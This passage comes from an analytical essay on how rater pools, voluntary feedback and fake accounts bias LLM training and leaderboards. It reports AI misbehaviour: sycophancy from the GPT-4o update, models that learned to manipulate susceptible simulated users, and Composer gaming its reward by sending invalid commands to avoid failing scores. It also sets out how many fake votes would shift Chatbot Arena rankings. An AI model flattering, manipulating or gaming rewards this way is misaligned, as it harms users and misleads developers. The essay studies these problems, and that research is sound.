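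Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. The tone became more "bubbly", and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. When taken too far, this kind of training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can earn a heart without improving the answer. The extra hearts could therefore mean that more people were satisfied, or that satisfied people clicked more often. Hearts do carry some information, since new users who gave them more often were also more likely to be active in their second week.

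*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account of chatbot training at Meta, explains why the developers did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users often skip the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. The developers kept the predictors only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. Behaviour that users don't intend as a rating has similar gaps. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer.

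The resulting errors can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where the estimated share of satisfactory answers was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. If response rates alone explained that gap, unhappy users would be nine or ten times as likely to respond as happy ones. In the paper's own tests on simulated feedback, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best correction was off by 4 to 13.

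The correction needs outside information about response rates, and without it the errors were still 22 to 33 points, because different levels of support can produce the same votes. The 29 votes above could come from 100 supporters of A responding at 20% and 900 supporters of B responding at 1%, or equally well from an even split with response rates of 4% and 1.8%. Morandi and Viswanathan think an operator can get the missing information from the feedback channel, for instance from the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. That seems optimistic, because the ratio depends on how many users are unhappy as well as on how readily they click.

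Voluntary feedback is still useful for finding faults. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers that a model wrote with and without users' feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the ones that hadn't fixed it. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge would lose the information in their feedback.

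### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company still considered the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

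OpenAI blamed the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI issued just after it withdrew the update, put more of the blame on feedback, saying that the company had focused too much on the short-term kind.

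Raters' modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation makes a model endorse false beliefs more often when endorsements are over-represented among its highly rewarded answers. If the reward for endorsing a user's mistake is 0.5 higher than for correcting it, and β, the weight on the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.25, training raises the rate of endorsement from 20% to 65%. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreement to stop the rate from rising, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

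OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial liked the update, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version than to rival versions, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to it.

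The evidence doesn't establish that an unrepresentative minority of clickers was to blame for the April update. OpenAI's account doesn't describe who had clicked. Daily return rates also include people who never press a button, so many ordinary users may have liked the update at first. The complaints that ended it also came from people who chose to speak up, as did a later campaign to keep GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's fans had once saved it from retirement and protested again when OpenAI set a new date in February 2026. By then 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, chose it daily. A vocal minority can be right, as the critics of the April update probably were, but the strength of its protest doesn't show how many others agree.

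After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, test for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight and improve its live trials. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and, in some cases, to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before release. An alpha phase might catch more faults, but its testers would still be volunteers.

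Some groups of raters favour agreement more than others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Volunteering can't explain all of this variation, since the paid crowdworkers had the largest overall difference and the datasets also differed in their prompts and instructions. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that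 human raters always reward flattery.

### When badly served users leave

A developer can still ask a silent user for an opinion. Someone who has stopped using the system is harder to reach, and the next model may learn nothing from them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this process in systems that developers keep retraining on their users' data, such as speech recognisers. For each group of users, they assume that:

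users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

As the model's errors on a group rise, a smaller share of that group stays. The developer then fits the next model to everyone present by minimising the average error, so a group that has shrunk counts for less.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, X and Y, arrive every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the model's error rate for that group. With errors of 10% for X and 20% for Y, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. A model refitted to this population might have errors of 5% for X and 30% for Y. The groups would then settle at 20,000 and 3,333, so Y would make up a seventh of the users despite being half of the newcomers.

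A model that starts out serving two groups equally can still end up serving only one. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users want the model to output −1, half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what they want. An output of 0 minimises the average loss and gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), 37% of each group stay. If a few extra +1 users then turn up by chance, the output moves towards +1, so more of them stay and more of the −1 users leave. Under this equation, the difference in numbers grows by about 10% a round at first, and eventually the model gives one group exactly what it wants. A small imbalance would die out if people's decisions to stay were less sensitive to the loss.

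Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. The developer considers many reweighted versions of the data, including one in which the smallest group is the whole population, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the version where it does worst. In practice, this means ignoring every example whose loss is below a threshold and squaring the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9, so the people the model serves worst have the most influence on training.

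In a simulated classification task, ordinary training began with high accuracy for both groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept it at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American and Standard American English and asked 1,000 crowd workers to type tweets with them. For people typing the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly for people typing the Standard American English tweets. The researchers used the survey answers to simulate departures rather than observing real ones, and they assigned each worker a dialect that might not have been the worker's own.

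No training method can protect a group that has almost vanished from the data. A remedy also has to address whatever makes people leave. In one example from *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), none of four fairness rules could keep the mix of users stable. The robust method is also vulnerable to fraud because it gives the most weight to the people the model fits worst, and Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily look like a badly served minority. They left open whether one algorithm could both protect the minority and keep out the attacker.

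Contractors are paid to stay, so this process matters most when developers train on ratings or conversations from their own users.

### When a change of audience improves the score

A model's approval rating can rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 60 of 100 users approve of a model and 30 of the other 40 leave, its approval rises from 60% to 86% even though the model hasn't improved. Training that rewards approval could therefore reward a model for driving critics away.

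*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms' incentives to cause auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data an algorithm receives that results from its own behaviour. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by predicting well or by ending up with more predictable readers. Inflammatory articles can change its readership by driving moderates away, and repeated exposure can give individual readers new interests. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

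Such an incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. If training scores each recommendation only on the next click, the system gets no credit for making next month's readers easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in that case, and "revealed" if the system would learn to exploit it given enough capacity and training. They built two tiny problems, which they call "unit tests", to find out when systems learn to exploit the incentive.

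In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the present loss but makes the next round easier, so a learner trained only for present accuracy should not do it.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

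| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round, but a learner that always defects earns −½ a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, so cooperation is a sign that training has made it respond to the longer-term incentive.

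Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tested meta-learning, a second layer of training that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed, although the rewards had not changed.

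The researchers suggest two causes. By the time the computer compares scores, learners that cooperated earlier are earning more, so it copies them. Cooperation also tends to persist, so a learner that is cooperating now probably did so last round and has a higher score as a result. This applies even if the computer compares scores after every round. The same correlation can also mislead an algorithm without meta-learning. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

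They then simulated a news site to test whether meta-learning would make a recommender change its audience faster. Some change was inevitable under any recommender, because showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much they liked the top article. Over 20 runs, population-based training, the meta-learning method, made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with meta-learning had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

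To fix this, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, a different learner then gets the benefit, so the computer is less likely to copy the one that cooperated. This nearly eliminated failures in the unit tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site.

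These experiments help distinguish an effect from a goal. In the process Hashimoto and colleagues describe, training does not reward a model for the departures it causes, so the shrinking minority is only an effect. Something closer to a goal appears when training favours a behaviour because it changes the audience. User figures can be identical in both cases, so a developer may have to compare training methods, as Krueger and colleagues did, to tell them apart. Even when training favours a behaviour for this reason, the system may have no representation of its audience. Christiano's warning about an agent that acts to earn ratings from outsiders concerns a goal in the fuller sense.

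A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best return rate is doing something similar to population-based training by hand. This procedure can favour a version that changes the chatbot's audience, even if nobody intends that.

### Susceptible users and missing ratings

A model can also gain approval from the same raters by changing what they think, or by finding those who approve too easily. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. When some simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the models learned to give them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models behaved harmfully with that group and normally with everyone else. Standard tests often missed this behaviour, and extra safety training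 and filtering only partly helped.

Language models played all the users, so the study showed what such training can produce but not how real people would respond. Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Users, by contrast, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

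Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages the AI had drafted soon regretted it, so approval at the time can differ from a person's later judgement.

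These conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the data came from volunteers, Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in how new models behaved, users' growing trust in AI, or a change in who gave feedback.

One deployed system learned to avoid bad ratings without changing any rater's opinion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor produces a new version as often as every five hours. It originally discarded any example in which Composer had sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer therefore learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low score. It also learned to ask clarifying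 questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor then began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

Composer removed ratings from the data, but it didn't choose its raters. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system deliberately recruiting, excluding or inventing its own raters. Simulated users and AI raters are common, but developers create them. Subtle exclusion might go unnoticed, because people who leave or stay silent don't submit ratings.

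### Keeping the pool independent of the model

A developer can avoid voluntary-response bias by choosing raters at random and asking them directly. In the opening example, a random 100 of the 1,000 users would include about 10 who prefer A, give or take 6. If everyone answered, that would be far more accurate than the volunteers' 69%. A live trial doesn't do this by itself, because it randomises which version people use, not who clicks afterwards. The developer also has to decide whether to sample people or conversations, since a sample of conversations gives heavy users more weight.

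A developer that already has voluntary ratings can correct them by following up a random sample of the people who didn't respond. The example has 971 such people, of whom 80 prefer A. A follow-up of 100 would find about 8 supporters of A, so the estimated total would be 20 + 971 × 0.08, or about 98 out of 1,000. This depends on getting the sampled people to reply. If only 50 of the 100 reply and 4 of them prefer A, anywhere from none to all of the other 50 could prefer A, so the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 54%. Payment and reminders would raise the response rate, but they cost money, and some users won't want a company asking about their conversations.

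To account for users who leave, the developer needs to fix a reference population before releasing the model. This could be everyone with an account on a certain date, including people who later leave. Approval in the earlier example would then stay at 60 out of 100 instead of rising to 60 out of 70. Medical trials often do the same by counting every patient assigned a treatment, including those who drop out. The developer would need to contact former users and admit newcomers on a schedule that doesn't depend on how they react to the model. Weighting the remaining raters to match the original population is cheaper, but it works only if the people who stayed in each group think like those who left it.

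Counting departures as failures seems a simpler way to stop a model from gaining by driving critics away, but it would also favour models that people return to often, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as approval.

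Random sampling can't show whether a model has changed the opinions of the people in the sample. A developer could compare their ratings with those of people who haven't used the model, or ask the same users again once they know how its advice turned out.

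## What if genuine raters exaggerate to get their way?

Even if a developer chooses raters at random and all of them reply, some may engage in strategic misreporting, which means giving a false rating to get a result they prefer. For example, someone who finds an assistant slightly too reckless might call it extremely reckless, because a stronger complaint could change the model more. Checks for carelessness do little to catch this, since a rater who misreports strategically may read the answers closely. An extreme rating doesn't prove misreporting either, because some people hold extreme views.

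### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters decide how cautious an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each prefers a result as close as possible to their own level. Each rater reports a level, and the developer could use the average of the reports or the median, which is the middle report.

| What the raters report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
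| Everyone is honest: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| The last rater exaggerates: 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| The last rater reports 7 and adds three false accounts: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Exaggerating works under the average because every report affects the result. Under the median, the last rater is already above the middle, so changing 7 to 10 doesn't change the result. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it away from the rating they want. The same is true for every rater, so the median is strategyproof here, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting, whatever the others do.

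The false accounts still raise the median to 6.5, halfway between the two middle reports, and a fourth would raise it to exactly 7. Strategyproofness limits what a rater can gain by changing one report, but not how many reports a person can submit. A strategyproof rule therefore need not resist false identities, which is a separate property. (Even the genuine account could gain in the last row, since reporting 8 would bring the midpoint to 7. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports closes that gap.)

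If everyone exaggerates when ratings are averaged, the result depends on where the scale ends. Suppose five raters want 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest reports average 8. Once nobody can gain by changing their report, the raters report 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, which average 7. The developer gets a less cautious assistant than honest reports would have produced, and most of the reports no longer match what the raters want.

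People do exaggerate when they can see how to gain from it. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects and gave each person an ideal division to aim for. When the result was the average of the votes, people mostly voted for extremes if the best tactic was easy to spot. Earlier experiments on a single quantity, including Marchese and Montefiori's *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior*, found similar behaviour. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, a rule based on medians drew more honest votes and left the groups better off overall, though many people still didn't vote sincerely.

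That rule wasn't fully strategyproof, because the medians for each project may not add up to the budget and so need rescaling. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, a voter wants to divide 100 units as 20, 20 and 60. If the voter asks for that honestly, the result is 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the voter asks for 35, 35 and 30 instead, the result is exactly 20, 20 and 60. No participant in the experiment managed to exploit such an opportunity, so a rule that is manipulable in theory may be fairly safe if the manipulation is hard to find. It is less safe if raters can ask an AI model to find the manipulation.

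### Exaggerating with comparisons

Raters can exaggerate even when they only choose between answers and give no scores. Because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as strong preferences, someone who would honestly pick the cautious answer 73% of the time can pick it every time and seem to care much more. Repeating some items wouldn't expose this rater, who would look unusually reliable.

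Raters can also change which answer wins by lying about answers that have no chance of winning. Suppose three raters compare every pair among answers A, B, C and D. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each answer is in nine comparisons. A wins eight and B wins seven, so A comes first under the Borda count that standard reward models follow. If the third rater falsely prefers C and D to A, A wins only six and B comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a developer collecting preferences has to design the sampling, incentives and aggregation rule together, with manipulation in mind.

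### What one dishonest rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of this problem for RLHF. In its model, each rater compares a fixed set of pairs, and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's reward to a rater is a sum of known features, such as directness or caution, weighted by that rater's preferences. A dishonest rater answers as if they had different weights, hoping to change how the finished model behaves. The developer wants the highest average reward across raters, who are assumed to be representative of the population.

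Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for diverse raters are manipulable. One of them maximises total reward. In a version of their example, Dana cares only about directness and Eli only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on caution. Dana pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes directness:

| | Dana's real reward | Dana's claimed reward | Eli's reward | Honest total | Reported total |
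|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dana's lie switches the winner from A to B, so she gains 0.25 and Eli loses 0.5. The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, protects whoever is worst off. If Eli values both features equally, the same lie works there too, because it makes A seem to leave Dana with nothing.

One dishonest rater can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose nine of ten raters each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B. The tenth gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has some unusual formatting that nobody cares about. If the method accepts rewards as high as 10, the tenth rater can claim that the formatting is worth 10. B's reported total then exceeds A's, so the method chooses B, and the real total falls from 9 to 0.01.

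This example follows the structure of Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof. It depends on the honest raters having weak preferences compared with the strongest claim the method will accept. With 20 honest raters instead of nine, the lie would fail. A lower cap on claims would also stop it, but would understate the needs of anyone with more at stake than the cap allows.

### Why honesty has a price

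The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, concerns rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. The theorem doesn't show how often such an opportunity arises or whether a voter would notice it.

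It also has exceptions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. The median is strategyproof in the caution example because the raters' preferences follow a single scale, so someone who wants 7 must prefer 6 to 5. But a language model can give a huge number of answers, and people's preferences among them rarely follow a single scale.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to preference learning by treating each possible answer as a candidate. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the same limits apply. Choosing at random helps a little. If the developer draws a rater by lottery and adopts that rater's favourite answer, nobody has a reason to lie, but the group's total reward can be far lower than it could have been. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else,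 and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice would give a total reward of 9.9, but the lottery always picks someone's favourite, which gives about 1.

In general, they prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. For a pool of 40, like InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%. Where raters mostly agree, the loss could be close to zero, because one person's favourite would suit nearly everyone.

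### A median for reward models

To avoid so large a loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm adapts the median to RLHF:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each rater's fitted weights, mark out the range of weights that the data can't rule out. More comparisons make the range narrower.
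3. Take one set of weights from each rater's range and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in step 1 and the cautious scoring in step 4.

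The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible if that weight is negative. A rater who likes caution can't gain by claiming to dislike it. They can still exaggerate how much they like it, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this can't make the result worse. Raters still have some incentive to lie, because a small set of comparisons might make a mild liking look like a dislike, and exaggerating guards against that.

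The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each rater's comparisons must also vary enough to reveal their views on every kind of model that training could produce, including bad ones, because a lie could steer training almost anywhere. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best model.

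The requirement that features vary independently is hard to meet. Warnings make an answer longer, so a developer can't freely combine maximum caution with maximum brevity. The setup also handles preferences for moderation poorly, such as those of the five raters in the opening example. A developer could add a feature such as "closeness to caution level 5", but it couldn't vary independently of caution.

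Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible average reward as raters and comparisons increase, but comparisons have to increase much faster than raters. Going from 10 raters to 100 multiplies one part of their upper limit on the error by ten, and offsetting that takes 100 times as many comparisons per rater, or 1,000 times as many in total. The actual error could be below this limit, so the algorithm could need far fewer comparisons in practice.

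The proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the average in a large pool, which fails when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6 but the median is −1, however many people take part. The algorithm would remove a feature that a large minority badly wants and the majority only mildly dislikes.

The results are theoretical, with no tests on language models or human raters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee for groups of raters who care only about how often the model gives their favourite answer. The guarantee limits what a group can gain by misreporting, and a group does best to name its real favourite.

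### Letting a random rater decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. They consider raters who, when honest, always pick the answer they prefer, so a rater can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. The trained model then has the same effect on average as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. If 62 of 100 raters prefer A in a single comparison, the model gives A 62% of the time. A supporter of A who votes for B lowers this to 61% and gains nothing.

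The two results are compatible because they describe different models. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulated select whichever answer or model scores highest, so a small lie can change which one is selected. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model gives answers in proportion to their support, so each vote has only a small, predictable effect. Their result also requires that the training questions match the ones people later ask, and that known features capture people's preferences. It doesn't cover a model trained heavily towards the highest reward. Such training can turn 62% support into 99% of answers, as calculated earlier.

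The drawback is that strength of preference no longer counts. If a few people would suffer badly from an answer that most people slightly prefer, a randomly chosen rater will usually pick it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no limit in the worst case. They also estimate it from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. The loss was limited in all four datasets because none had a small group with very strong preferences opposing a large, nearly indifferent majority. These estimates assume honest raters and don't test whether people would be honest under the rule.

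Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, in effect by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Like MaxMin-RLHF, such rules reward exaggerated complaints.

### Who would have a reason to lie?

Paid annotators usually have little to gain from steering a model, and disagreeing with the client may lose them work. The larger problem with them is low effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) argues that when annotators work with a very reliable AI tool, paying for accuracy gives them little reason to try harder, because most answers will be right anyway. Paying for honest reports works better against low effort than against political motives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideology among the things that may influence labellers, and an annotator with strong views on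 abortion or immigration could well care how a popular assistant discusses them. In a team of 40, one person might supply 2.5% of the ratings, which is enough to matter on a close question.

An ordinary user has a stake in how the model behaves but much less influence, since one thumbs-down among millions changes almost nothing. Personalisation gives users more influence, because one user's behaviour can determine what that user sees. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated music after reading different descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Half expected personal recommendations afterwards. Participants adapted their behaviour to what they believed about the algorithm, and in a survey many people admitted "gaming" the recommenders they used. Users could do the same with a chatbot that learns their individual tastes, though each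 would mainly affect their own experience.

People will also try to shape an AI that they won't benefit from. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The sums were $1 to $6, and each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when they wouldn't face that AI themselves. They kept doing so in a later session, when their choices no longer trained an AI.

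This is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it, but the change isn't clearly misreporting. Someone might accept an unfair offer of a dollar for themselves and sincerely want an AI to offer fair splits. Their altered choices would then reflect the AI they want better than their ordinary choices would. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), found that participants tended to reject unfair offers, even though accepting them could have earned them more both immediately and later. This suggests they acted on intuition more than on a plan for personal gain.

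Organised groups can have more influence than individuals, and they may not need to lie. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, fans using the hashtag #Keep4o changed its mind within days, according to Lai's (2026) study of 1,482 posts. OpenAI later said that it had considered these users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Fortune reports. The fans protested openly, and there is no evidence that they gave false ratings. A group could also recruit sincere members into a rater pool. If three real people who want a caution level of 10 join the five raters in the opening example, the median rises to 6.5, as it did with three false accounts. No strategyproof rule prevents this, because everyone has told the truth.

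Employees of a competitor perhaps have the clearest motive to do harm, although there seems to be no public case of one joining a rater pool under a single genuine account to spoil a model. A strategyproof rule wouldn't screen out such a person either. It removes raters' reason to lie about what they want, but a saboteur can honestly want a worse model, and the rule will count that preference like any other.

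The evidence on human raters is indirect. Voting experiments show that people exaggerate when the tactic is obvious, and the studies of games and music show that people adapt to algorithms that learn from them. No published experiment, including work from 2026, seems to have measured how much people misreport when they have a stake in a chatbot's behaviour and have been told how their ratings will be combined. A developer could run one fairly cheaply by assigning each rater a goal for the model, as Puppe and Rollmann did with budgets, and comparing the ratings under different aggregation rules.

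## How much can fake accounts change a ranking or a model?

A strategyproof rule removes a rater's reason to misreport, but it doesn't stop one person from submitting ratings from many accounts. Suppose 62 of 100 genuine raters prefer answer A and 38 prefer B. If someone adds 25 fake accounts that all vote for B, B wins 63 to 62, even though no genuine rater has changed their mind. The fake accounts make up 20% of the enlarged pool of 125.

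To reverse a majority, false votes only have to outnumber the winner's lead:

| Genuine votes for A and B | False votes that put B ahead | Share of the enlarged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 81 | 45% |
| 62 to 38 | 25 | 20% |
| 51 to 49 | 3 | 3% |
| 6,200 to 3,800 | 2,401 | 19% |
| 5,100 to 4,900 | 201 | 2% |
| 3 to 2 | 2 | 29% |

The share of votes that must be fake to change a result depends almost entirely on how close the contest is. The number of fake accounts needed also grows with the number of genuine votes, and this number usually matters more because an attacker pays for accounts. Two accounts can overturn a 3 to 2 vote, and preference data often has only one or two ratings for each comparison.

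False accounts can also change a trained model before they reverse any majority. In the earlier example of heavy training, with β at 0.1, honest ratings led the model to give A 99% of the time. Ten false votes for B lower that to 93%, 25 lower it to 46%, and 35 lower it to 16%. The first ten votes have much less effect than the next 25 because heavy training exaggerates small differences when the vote is nearly even.

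### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena fits Bradley-Terry ratings to all the votes, so a model's rank depends on which models it beat as well as how often it won.

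Two groups of researchers estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank. Both cast their false votes only in offline copies of the leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million past votes, so neither changed the live ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, assumed an attacker who could recognise a chosen model's answers 95% of the time despite the anonymity. These are some of their results:

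| Change in a model's rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd up to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 5th up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The two columns differ because the site picks which models to compare. With 129 models, any given model appears in about one of every 65 comparisons, and the simulated attacker didn't vote in the others.

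Huang and colleagues put the number of votes needed at roughly a thousand, and write that moving a model by one place takes fewer. Their results include exceptions, such as the 3,125 votes needed to push the third-placed model down to fourth. That model already had 77,509 votes, compared with 14,514 for the model in first place, so each false vote had less effect. Models near the bottom had only a few thousand votes each and were much easier to move.

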